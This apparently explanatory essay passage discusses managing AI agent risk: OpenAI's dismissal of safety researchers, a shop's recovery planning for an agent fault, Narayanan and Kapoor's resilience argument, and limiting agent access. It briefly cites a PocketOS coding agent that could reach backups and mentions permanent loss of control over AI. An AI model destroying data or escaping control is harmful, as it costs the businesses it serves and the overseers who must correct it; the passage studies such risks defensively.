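OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors, while defending its dismissal of three safety researchers, according to Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The researchers warn that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. If they are right, outside assessors will have a harder job, because employees often know which parts of a safety case are weakest.

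### Planning for the bound to fail

Even a careful assessor with full access will have some doubt about a bound's premises, so nobody should rely on the bound alone. The shop also needs a plan for a loss above $100,000.

Suppose a fault costs the shop $100,000 immediately and damages its records, so that it loses another $20,000 for each day it can't trade. If the shop takes ten days to recover, the total is $300,000. If it keeps good backups and has practised restoring them, it might recover in two days and lose $140,000. But the agent must not be able to reach the backups, unlike the coding agent at PocketOS, which could.

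Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to society as a whole. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI policy should centre on resilience, which means preparing to limit damage and adapt when something goes wrong. They want governments to fund research on AI risks, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and build technical expertise. They would also strengthen defences that are useful with or without AI, such as computer security and preparation for pandemics.

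Narayanan and Kapoor argue against keeping powerful AI in a few hands. If only a few companies are allowed to supply advanced models, many organizations will depend on each one, and a single failure can do more damage. They therefore favour competition and open models, which also let more defenders find and fix weaknesses. But developers can't withdraw open models, so relying on them for resilience gives up one way to stop an incident.

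The main objection is that some harm, such as a leak of customers' addresses, can't be undone. Better hospitals and faster vaccines could save many lives in an engineered pandemic, but not people who died before help arrived. People might have no chance to learn from the mistake if they permanently lost control of AI systems, and nobody would be left to recover after extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that much of their programme takes effect before or during a disaster. A hospital that fixes its security flaws may prevent a theft of records, and early reports of an outbreak can keep it small. They also regard catastrophic loss of control as speculative, and worry that drastic measures against it would concentrate power and make society more fragile. Their reply is persuasive for harm that builds slowly enough for people to respond, but much weaker for harm that is complete before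 anyone can act.

OpenAI uses a similar distinction to decide which dangers to prepare for in advance. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a risk priority if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable." For models with the most dangerous level of capability, the framework requires safeguards during development, before there is a product to withdraw.

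For harm of this kind, the shop has to rely mostly on limits set in advance. If the agent can search the whole customer database, one fault could expose every address in it, and no recovery plan would undo that. If the agent can open only the address on the claim it is handling, and it handles 500 claims a day, it can expose at most 500 addresses between reviews.
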